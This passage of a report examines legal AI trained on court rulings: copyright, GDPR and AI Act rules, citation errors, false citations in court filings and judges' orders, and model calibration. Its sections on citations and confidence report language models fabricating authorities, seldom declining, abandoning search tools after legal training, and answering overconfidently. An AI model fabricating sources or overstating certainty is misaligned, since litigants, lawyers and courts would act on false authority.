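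The decision's implications for language models are less clear. ROSS's system could only return existing passages, and the Third Circuit stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that the court's analysis should worry defendants in those cases (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). On December 2, 2026, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and ROSS plans to take it to the Supreme Court, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026).

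This decision poses little risk to a developer who trains only on the text of American opinions, since Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in them. The greater risk comes from material publishers add, such as headnotes, which can slip into a corpus along with the rulings, and topic labels, which developers may be tempted to use as training targets. ROSS never contested the originality of Westlaw's topic system in its briefs, so the appeals court didn't rule on that question.

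### When a model contains personal data

Copyright law does not protect the nurse's privacy. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person, so it clearly applies to a corpus of rulings with names. Whether it applies to a model trained on that corpus is less clear, because the model consists of parameters and has no separate record of Daniel Moser that someone could look up.

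The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, considers in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on such data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the chance is insignificant that somebody could extract their data from the model or obtain it through a query, even by accident. Authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

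It is hard to prove this by testing. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 litigants at random from a corpus of 100,000, tries to extract their names from the model and gets none. If the model leaks a share *p* of all the names, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. The largest *p* that the test can't rule out, at the usual 5% threshold, therefore satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.003. A model that passed the test perfectly might still leak the names of 300 people. A different method of extraction might also work better than the one the developer tried.

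The EDPB says that a model can't be anonymous if it is built to answer questions about particular people with personal data from its training. Lawyers in common-law countries refer to cases by the parties' names, so a model trained to recite case citations from memory may well fall into this category. Developers have less reason to make a model memorize citations if it can look them up in a database, although the database then contains the personal data.

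If a model isn't anonymous, running it counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis. Many developers rely on legitimate interest. To do so, they must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and weigh it against the interests of the people whose data is used. One factor is whether those people could reasonably expect this use. A litigant may know that a ruling is public without expecting a company to train a model on it.

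Article 10 of the GDPR further restricts the use of criminal rulings. It allows the processing of personal data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where a law with appropriate safeguards authorises it. If a German court had convicted the nurse, a private developer would need more than a legitimate interest to train on a copy of the ruling that names the nurse.

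A company that deploys somebody else's model must also check, in proportion to the risk, that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. But if the developer broke the law in training and then made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the breach should not affect the model's later use. This gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from a finished model. It also means that the people in the rulings may be unable to stop such a model from being used, although an authority can still take action against the developer over the original training.

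In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. It depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. The court that convicted the nurse still has his file, so the masked ruling remains personal data for that court, but a developer who has only the masked text may be outside the GDPR.

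That could change even if the text stays the same, because the EDPB's factors include the cost and time of identifying someone and the technology available. An agent that can identify some people for a few dollars each makes it harder to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try.

### How the EU AI Act treats judicial systems

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their intended use. Its third annex lists high-risk uses, including helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case (European Union, 2024). A legal reasoning model that a judge uses to work out a defendant's sentence is therefore normally high-risk. Software that anonymises rulings is not, because the Act's preamble treats anonymisation as an ancillary task that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

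The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also leaves lawyers' tools outside the category because, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains, lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same model could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a defence lawyer does. This makes some sense, since only a judge can impose the model's mistake on the nurse. But if the model underestimates the nurse's chances, a lawyer who relies on it may advise him not to appeal, and no judge will see the mistake.

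The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and examine the training data for bias. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose. This standard may be hard to meet with a corpus of published rulings, which leaves out settled disputes and contains few acquittals.

As of December 2026, none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III, they now start on December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Other parts of the Act kept their dates. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency duties generally apply from August 2, 2026, so a legal chatbot for the public must already make clear that it is a machine.

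### Open justice and limits on reuse

Open justice is the principle that courts should work in public so that people can check how courts use their power. Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic argue in *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives* (2023) that access to the law should be guaranteed and publicly funded. They also doubt that the Find Case Law service provides as much case law as it could or should.

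People who want to check on courts need bulk analysis at least as much as access to single rulings. Nobody can find a sentencing gap between men and women from one ruling like the nurse's. Yet a researcher who compared the judges named in French rulings, as TRAC did with American judges, would risk prosecution. The French ban also doesn't fully end judge profiling, because experienced lawyers know the local judges by reputation. It leaves that advantage to clients who can afford those lawyers.

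One reason to limit reuse is to protect litigants. A court publishes the nurse's ruling so that the public can scrutinise the court, but a company with a copy of every ruling could use them for a different purpose, by compiling a list of all convicted nurses and selling it to hospitals. The courts' arrangements reflect a similar concern about purpose. The National Archives' *Public sector re-use* explains that the Archives handle the data on the courts' behalf "for publication purposes only". A court also has good reason to ask questions before it releases copies, because it can't call them back.

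The English licence addresses this risk only in part. It can restrain a company that wants to stay within the law, but it doesn't cover someone who asks an agent to identify the man in a single ruling, because that isn't a bulk search. Honest researchers still have to apply, which will be hardest for those with little money or legal help.

Rules about particular uses would fit the problem better than rules about bulk analysis. The French ban targets a particular use, but it protects judges, who exercise public power and have a weaker claim to be left alone than the people they judge. Article 10 of the GDPR is closer to what the nurse needs. It allows only an official authority to control a comprehensive register of criminal convictions, which would prohibit the list of convicted nurses and still leave room for research on sentencing. However, a European authority would struggle to enforce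 it against a company abroad that already has the rulings.

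## False and misused citations

A model may cite rulings badly even if its developer had the right to train on them. A legal citation lets readers find and check the authority for a statement. In "Strickland v. Washington, 466 U.S. 668 (1984)", Strickland and Washington are the parties, 466 is the volume of the United States Reports, 668 is the page where the ruling starts, and 1984 is the year of the decision. Lawyers often add a pincite, the exact page that supports their point.

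### Kinds of citation error

Suppose an American court had convicted the nurse, mainly because his colleague testified that she saw him at the drug cabinet. In the appeal, his lawyer writes that a court can't convict anyone on the word of a single witness, and adds a citation. That citation could be wrong in at least seven ways.

| Error | Problem with the citation in the nurse's brief |
|---|---|
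| Fabricated case | no such case exists |
| Mismatched name | the volume and page belong to a different case |
| Wrong pincite | the case supports the point, but on another page |
| Misquotation | the words in quotation marks do not appear in the case |
| Unsupported claim | the case is real but says nothing about single witnesses |
| Outdated authority | a later court overruled the case |
| Overstated authority | the passage comes from a dissent, or from a court that doesn't bind this one |

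In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found all but the last two of these in American court filings. One lawyer cited a Pennsylvania case with a database number that belongs to an unrelated New York case. Another cited a real defamation ruling for a requirement that the ruling never mentions.

Fabricated citations attract the most attention, but they are the easiest of these errors to catch, since anyone with access to a full legal database can look for the case. If the case is real but doesn't support the claim, someone has to read it to catch the error. Reading it still won't reveal whether it was later overruled, because the text of the ruling stays the same.

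Statutes go out of date too. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the law cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law as it stood on September 1, 2026. In 51% of the decisions, the legislature had since amended or repealed something the court cited. For the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, the figure was 67%. A model that learns its statutes from rulings therefore learns a lot of old law. Correcting the rulings wouldn't fix this, because the citations were right when the courts made them.

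### Legal warrant

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose testing legal answers more strictly, by whether the authority licenses the claim. They call this relation legal warrant.

In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The citation would pass a check for existence and relevance, but someone who read the answer on day 35 might give up an appeal they still had time to file.

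Taranukhin and Shwartz write warrant as a relation with three parts:

$$W(c, a, k)$$

Here *c* is the claim, *a* is the authority and *k* is the context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The claim is warranted if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the relevant date and has the legal status the answer gives it. In the example, citing *a* for *c* would be fine in a dispute between two private companies, and is an error only because *k* includes a federal agency.

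The test applies only to claims that could change what the user does. It also allows creative legal arguments. The nurse's lawyer may argue that courts should stop convicting on one witness's word, as long as the brief presents this as an argument and discloses the rulings against it.

A model that refused every question would avoid unwarranted claims but wouldn't help users. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore separately score whether the model was right to answer, narrow its answer, ask for missing facts, warn the user, correct a false assumption or decline.

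The proposal matches how a careful lawyer reads a citation, but there is little evidence that it would change the results of real tests. The pilot has six prompts and 18 answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all the answers themselves and designed the prompts so that the easy checks would pass. The pilot shows that annotators can apply the labels, but not how often models fail. Labelling would also be expensive, because a legally trained reviewer has to confirm what each answer claims.

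The Thai study provides better evidence because it used real models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the correct section numbers for past cases, but with today's text instead of the text in force at the time. On the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10. A measure of how well the cited sections matched the court's, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.04. The harm was modest, but a test that checks only section numbers would have missed most of it.

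### Why models learn the form first

Citations in American rulings follow nearly the same format. That format appears millions of times in the training data, so a model learns that a case name is followed by a number, an abbreviation, another number and a year. But the right numbers for a particular case appear only where a court cites that case.

The usual measure of error shows how much this matters. Suppose a model knows the format but has no idea of the page, and gives each of 1,000 possible page numbers the same probability. If each number is a single token, the error at that token is

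$$-\ln\frac{1}{1000} \approx 6.9$$

Learning the right page would remove almost all of this error each time the citation appears. The total reduction would be about 34,500 for a landmark case that 5,000 rulings cite, but only about 14 for a ruling in the nurse's appeal that two later rulings cite. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce total error, so the model will probably learn the page for the landmark case and may never learn the other one.

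When someone asks for an authority on a point of law, the model has to produce a page number even when it hasn't learned the right one. A number picked almost at random looks as well formed as the correct one. Judges don't leave blanks in their citations, so rulings contain hardly any examples of a writer admitting that they can't recall a case. The problem is worst for cases that rarely appear in the training data, because the model has learned much less about them but writes their citations just as fluently.

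If this explanation is right, models should make fewer mistakes with statutes than with precedents, since courts cite the main articles of a code again and again. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) found a large difference of this kind in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. A law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 exam answers written by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 references to laws were false, compared with 66.9% of the 441 references to precedents.

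These models are old now and only one person checked the answers, but the gap is too wide for either fact to explain. The rate of false references can also understate the problem, because it doesn't reflect how many references each answer contains. In the study, without examples or statutes in the prompt, o3 made about 32 references per answer and GPT-4o about 5. Since o3's were also false more often, its average answer had 11 false references, compared with fewer than one for GPT-4o.

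Extra training on legal text doesn't seem to be enough to make models recall citations reliably. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on naming from memory the authorities that real American opinions cited. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, scored 3.8, the same as a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Recognising a bad citation is evidently much easier than recalling a good one, since SaulLM scored 76, the highest of all the models, at spotting wrong volume and page numbers in citations it was shown.

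Chen and colleagues counted only the authorities that the court itself had used, so a model got no credit for citing another real and relevant case. A score of 6.8 therefore doesn't mean that over 90% of the citations were fabricated. It is more worrying that the models seldom declined to answer. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. The prompt encouraged this by telling them to list authorities directly. When Chen and colleagues told three smaller models not to guess, one declined 37% of the time and another 2%. None of the three became noticeably better at naming the right authority.

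Training a model to cite from memory can make it worse at using documents. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) describes a legal question-answering model that learned to end its answers with well-formed citations, whether or not they were relevant. When the prompt included the evidence, the model's score for citing it fell to 8%. Training on a mix of citing from memory and citing from supplied documents helped only partly.

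LegalOne's approach of training a model to answer as if from its own knowledge may reduce invented citations for statutes that the model has learned well. But for rarely cited rulings, it could teach the model to write citations from memory when it should look them up, which is a reason to doubt the approach.

### Measured rates

Early studies found that models often hallucinated, meaning that they presented false content as fact. Dahl and co-authors reported in 2024 that general-purpose models hallucinated on legal questions at least 58% of the time. Magesh and co-authors then tested commercial research tools that use retrieval, some of which the sellers had advertised as free of hallucinations. These tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their figures can't be compared directly with the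 share of citations that are false, because they counted any false or badly supported answer.

To measure the share of false citations, Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The requests resembled filings that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its volume and page.

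About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which came out more than a year later. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The real error rates must be higher, since this count excludes misquotations and real cases that don't support the claims they are cited for.

Even a 1.23% rate of false citations adds up over a brief, just as missed names do in a masked ruling. The table shows the chance of at least one false citation in a brief if errors are independent.

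| Citations in the brief | GPT-4o at its best (1.23%) | GPT-5.1 (6.57%) | GPT-3.5 (about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 49% | 94% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 39% | 93% | nearly 100% |

Errors probably aren't independent here either, because a model that doesn't know an area of law will get several citations wrong there. If false citations came in groups of four, a brief with 20 citations would have only five independent chances of error, and the risk of at least one false citation would be 6% for the best GPT-4o model and 29% for GPT-5.1.

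Newer models also put more citations in each document. If a model halves its error rate but cites twice as many cases, the lawyer has just as many false citations to find among twice as many to check. The cases are also less well known, which makes them harder to check. Courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Citing less famous cases could improve legal arguments, since they may fit the facts more closely, but the model's memory is weakest for these cases.

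Such rates are only as reliable as the database used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same generated text against two versions of a national registry of court decisions, built ten weeks apart. The share of citations that appeared to be false fell from 15% to 21% with the first version to 0.1% to 1.1% with the second, and the ranking of the four systems changed. Most of the citations that had appeared false were to real decisions missing from the first version. Liu and colleagues' figures are less vulnerable to this error because they also used Westlaw, but a study that relied on a free database alone could easily mistake an obscure case for a fake one.

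Several versions of ChatGPT have come out since GPT-5.1, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them. The best evidence on current models is from Thailand. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 500 questions drawn from court decisions. The strongest models almost never invented a section of a statute, even when answering from memory. That is a big improvement, but statutes are easier than case law, as the Japanese results show. Models might do worse on a similar test of American case law, which has millions of rarely cited rulings.

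### What a search tool changes

A model with a search tool can copy a citation from the document instead of recalling the page number. In the Thai test, search cut the commercial models' rate of invented sections to nearly zero and improved the answers of 27 of the 33 models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 3.79 to 6.39 out of 10, while that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had already learned much of the law, rose only from 7.40 to 7.78.

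The six models that did worse with the search tool rarely used it, and four never did. One of those four was OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which its developers had trained further on Thai legal text. Its base model averaged 2.9 searches per question. After the legal training it made none, and its score with the tool available fell from 1.45 to 0.87. The training also did not improve its answers from memory.

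GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal had a better result. Its legal training raised the number of searches per question from 10.3 to 16.1 and its score from 4.80 to 5.43, although its score when answering from memory fell slightly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that this model learned how to search for and apply the law rather than learning the law itself. This evidence comes from only two models, and their training data may have included many things besides rulings. Even so, developers who train a model on legal text should check afterwards that it still uses its tools.

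A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. In the Thai test, even the commercial models matched the court's choice of sections only moderately well when they searched, with F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.66. Many of the extra sections they cited came from the same statutes as the court's and may have been relevant. But the scores rose to between 0.86 and 0.92 when the prompt supplied the right sections, so the models had missed some of them when searching.

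The search must also retrieve the right version of the law. If the nurse took the morphine in March 2024 and the legislature rewrote the theft statute in 2025, a search of current law may find a rule that doesn't apply to him. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend filtering by date in the search program itself and keeping repealed provisions in the index. When the relevant law had been repealed and the model didn't have access to it, scores fell by 0.79 points, about three times the loss when the model was given an amended version.

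Retrieval therefore probably makes unsupported citations a larger share of the remaining errors. A court won't notice an unsupported citation by searching for the case name. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that in October 2026 an American federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from Westlaw's AI tool without confirming them.

### False citations in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief with cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned them on June 22, 2023. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, has since built a database of similar cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

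Charlotin logged 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to that date. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks the problem is smaller than its reputation suggests. Liu and colleagues had concluded in June that false citations in court were growing steadily, but their chart shows the cumulative number of filings, which can't go down.

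The recent fall may be partly an illusion too, because cases take time to reach the database. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The November total includes 944 cases from before 2026, which is 254 more. A few dozen of those may date from late December, but most must be earlier cases that Charlotin found later. If he also finds more cases from the summer of 2026, the drop of 86 between the first and third quarters could shrink or disappear.

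Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was unconfirmed. It can't show how often filings contain false citations, because it leaves out those that nobody noticed and there is no count of all the filings written with AI. The cases also provide little evidence about models trained on rulings because, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the people involved were mostly using chatbots.

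About 60% of the American cases involve people without a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If the nurse appealed on his own, he might not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and he probably couldn't afford the databases lawyers use to check. Lawyers, who have less of an excuse, account for the other 40%.

Some courts have gone beyond warnings. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred them to the state bar (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In June 2026, another judge removed lawyers from a case after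 finding that both had used AI to argue it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

Penalties come after the damage, and a sanction that ends a case can hurt a client who never saw the brief. Florida's Supreme Court tried to prevent the errors by amending the state's court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Texas has proposed a similar rule. Such a rule might help with lawyers who don't bother to check, but it doesn't give the nurse access to a database.

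### False material in a judge's orders

Judges and their staff use these tools too. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order listed 11 plaintiffs who were not part of the case, quoted phrases that don't appear in the law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. Wingate later said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and the court had published the draft by mistake.

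When the state pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version bearing the original date and removed the first one from public view. The corrected version still cited an appeals court case that doesn't exist. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later order blocking the law and gave the case to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The court imposed no sanction.

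The other side and the judge can catch a false citation in a lawyer's brief before the judge rules. With Wingate's order, the other side caught many of the errors at once, but he had already ruled, and undoing the result took 15 months and an appeal. False citations in rulings are also harder for developers to filter out, because a ruling's text normally carries the court's authority and nothing in Wingate's corrected order marked the case as false.

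### Whether false citations return to the training data

There is good evidence that models invent cases and that court rulings then mention them. Many people worry that the next models will learn these cases from the rulings, but there is very little evidence that this happens.

False cases do get into rulings and legal databases. Judge Castel discussed the invented cases in *Mata* by name and attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a do-not-cite watermark. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially included the copy's full text and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days, they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers, as UNC Law Library recounts.

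By June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that mention suspected false citations, and Westlaw on 797. The citations remain in the text because they are part of the court's record. The warnings may not reach a training corpus. The publishers add them, so rulings collected from court websites won't have them. A developer who bought access to a commercial database and stripped out the editorial material, to avoid a copyright dispute like the one over Westlaw's headnotes, would delete the warnings too.

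Corpora that stop before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as Harvard's scans, should contain almost none of this material. Those still growing, such as CourtListener, probably contain a good deal of it, though 889 decisions would be fewer than one in 10,000 of CourtListener's opinions.

No published experiment seems to show a model citing a false case because a ruling in its training data mentioned that case. This is probably rare, since models mostly memorise text that recurs in their training data, and courts seldom repeat a false citation. Other courts have cited *Mata* almost 300 times, but only one has cited *Varghese*, in a 2026 decision that disciplined a lawyer. When a court does mention a fake case, it usually explains that the case is fake, so a model may learn that too. False authorities that a court has accepted as real, as in Wingate's order, are a greater danger, and nobody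 knows how many there are.

Scientific publishing shows how far false references can spread. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Courts may catch more, because an opposing lawyer has a much stronger reason to look for mistakes than a peer reviewer does. The audit doesn't show that later models repeat these references.

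A more general fear is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare parts of the original data, which would include rare precedents. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews some theoretical work suggesting that even 0.1% of synthetic text can stop a model from improving, as well as the objection that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. A ruling that quotes one invented case is still almost entirely a judge's own writing, so the 0.1% figure can't be applied to the number of such rulings. It would be more relevant if courts began to draft a large share of their rulings with AI, whether or not those rulings contained false citations.

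A model can also repeat a false citation it was never trained on. A search tool might retrieve a ruling that quotes a fake case and pass the quotation to the model, which then cites the case. *Varghese* had working links on Westlaw and Lexis for a few days, so such material can end up even in a trusted database. As with an overturned ruling, a developer can fix this without retraining the model.

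Researchers could test directly whether models learn false citations from rulings. Charlotin's database and the publishers' warnings identify hundreds of rulings that name false cases. A team could continue training one model on these rulings and an identical copy on similar rulings without false citations, then ask both for authorities on the same points of law. If only the first model cited the false cases, it would have learned them from the rulings. The team could also vary how often each false case appeared and whether the ruling called it false, to learn how much repetition it takes before a model cites the case and whether a court's warning prevents this.

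## Judicial certainty and model confidence

Judges rarely admit in a ruling that they don't know something, and models trained on rulings may learn to write the same way. Suppose the nurse asks a model whether his appeal will succeed, and it answers that the appeal will clearly fail. The answer sounds confident, but confidence can mean several things.

Tone is the choice of wording, such as "clearly" here. A stated probability is a figure, such as a 90% chance that the appeal fails. Stability is how often the model repeats its answer when asked the same question again, for example 18 times out of 20. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Nobody can judge calibration from the nurse's case alone, because his appeal will either fail or succeed.

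Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points, so it is overconfident. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a calibrated model would usually get between 84 and 96 right. With only 10 questions, 7 right answers would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated model would get 7 or fewer right about 7% of the time.

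Models usually state different levels of confidence for different questions. Researchers therefore group the answers by confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total, acc is the share of right answers and conf is the average stated confidence. If the same model also answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its overall error is 10 points.

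A calibrated model can still be useless. Courts dismissed about 76% of the appeals in the Swiss training data, so a model that gave every appeal a 76% chance of being dismissed would be well calibrated even if it ignored their text.

The worry about training on rulings rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Rulings present close cases as settled.
2. Models trained on rulings learn to do the same.
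3. Readers, and perhaps the models themselves, take the certain tone as a sign of reliability.

There is good evidence that American appeal judges overstate their certainty in their rulings. The evidence that training on these rulings makes models overconfident is weaker, and later stages of training may contribute more to overconfidence than the judges' prose does.

### How rulings come to sound certain

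*Judicial Overstating* (Simon and Scurich, 2013) argues that American appeal rulings habitually give too many reasons and present the result as the only correct one. The judges in the nurse's appeal might struggle over whether one witness is enough to convict him, then publish a ruling that presents the answer as inevitable under the law.

The legal realists of the early 20th century argued that rules alone don't determine what judges do, and that a judge's experience and sense of fairness also matter. On this view, a judge may reach a decision first and find the legal reasons afterwards.

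In *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004), the law professor Dan Simon offers a psychological explanation in which the judge is sincere. He describes "coherence-based reasoning", in which the facts and premises shape the conclusion, but the emerging conclusion also changes how the judge sees them. Once the judge leans towards one side, that side's arguments start to look stronger and the other side's weaker. By the time the judge writes the ruling, the case may no longer feel close.

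Another article by Simon (2004) describes an experiment in which he and Keith Holyoak varied the information participants received on one point in a dispute. More participants decided for the side that the information favoured. Participants' views on the other points shifted in the same direction, even on points with little or no connection to the first. Similarly, a judge who learns that the nurse's colleague has excellent eyesight might start to find the hospital's drug records more convincing too.

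Dissents are a counterexample, because they show that a case was close. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports about 13,000 US federal appeals court decisions since 1950 in which one of three judges dissented, not counting very short and very long decisions. Judges also occasionally express doubt openly in their opinions. In a rare kind called *dubitante*, a judge accepts the result but records doubts about it.

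These exceptions weaken the first premise but don't refute it. A dissenting judge is often as certain of the opposite answer as the majority is of its own, and many civil-law courts publish no dissents. But Simon and Scurich describe American appeal courts, so their account may not apply to a short criminal judgment from a Chinese trial court.

### What models learn from judges' prose

Models can learn to write like a judge. *JudgeMeNot* (Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg, 2026) describes models that imitate individual judges in Hebrew. Each model trained first on a judge's decisions, word by word, and then on questions and answers that software had created from those decisions. This combination matched the judges' vocabulary, style and meaning better than other methods did.

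The abstract calls the results "indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges", which is too strong. According to Paper Notes' *JudgeMeNot*, an unofficial summary, the claim rests on a test of whether a program could distinguish real text from generated text. The program was right 70.3% of the time for the original model and 49.8% for the fully trained one, which is no better than guessing. It told two human judges apart 84.3% of the time. The trained model's writing is an impressive imitation of how judges write, but the test doesn't show that the model would decide a new case as the judge would.

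Nor does sounding like a judge have to make a model's probabilities wrong. Suppose courts convict in 70 of every 100 cases with nearly identical facts. If a model gives "guilty" the probability *q*, its average error in next-token prediction is

$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The model can learn to write "the defendant is clearly guilty" in the tone of a judge while its probability for "guilty" still matches the courts' record.

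Reinforcement learning has a different effect. If the reward is 1 for matching the court and 0 otherwise, the average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest when *q* is 1. Training now pushes the model to answer "guilty" every time, although it will be wrong in 30 cases out of 100. Rewards of this kind, such as LegalOne's for predicting judgments, are a more direct cause of overconfidence than the wording of rulings.

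Developers also train chat models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters prefer decisive answers, the model will become more decisive whatever texts it was trained on. The citation tests described earlier fit this explanation, since nearly all the models named a specific case instead of declining, with or without extra legal training. But the tests don't rule out the influence of court rulings, because general-purpose models were trained on rulings too. The LegalOne paper compares versions of its model with different stages of training. Asking each version for a probability on the same questions would show which stage damages calibration most.

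### How readers respond to certainty

Judges might overstate their reasons because they think the public respects a firm ruling. Simon and Scurich tested whether it does by showing lay people different versions of judges' reasons. The participants rated the judges and their decisions more favourably when the opinion acknowledged that both sides had a point.

This is evidence against the third premise, but it concerns judges, not models. Approving of an opinion is also different from acting on it. The nurse might prefer a balanced answer but still give up his appeal because he got only a confident one.

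People who filed invented citations in court evidently trusted a model too much. Their cases don't show whether the model's confident tone persuaded them, since some may just have been too busy to check.

Apart from its tone, readers may also trust a model because its legal analysis seems neutral and objective. Coan and Surden (2025) describe this appearance of neutrality and compare it to the old dream of making law so precise that a judge's own views no longer matter. A reader who trusts the model because it has no stake in the case may keep trusting it even if it writes more cautiously.

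### Unstable answers to close questions

A model that answers a legal question confidently may give a different answer when asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to reduce each decision to a short summary of the facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with names changed and no hint of the result. They then asked each of three models 20 times which side should win each case, with the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness.

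| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

o1 was also tested on 50 of the questions, and it gave conflicting answers to 14. Its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

These figures probably understate how often answers are unstable, because a model that gives the minority answer to a question 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of giving the same answer in all 20 attempts, which makes the question look stable.

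Stability is also a poor guide to accuracy. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 89.4% of the questions, but at most 59% of those stable answers agreed with the court, even assuming that all its answers to the other questions were wrong. Treating 20 identical answers as near certainty would therefore have been badly overconfident.

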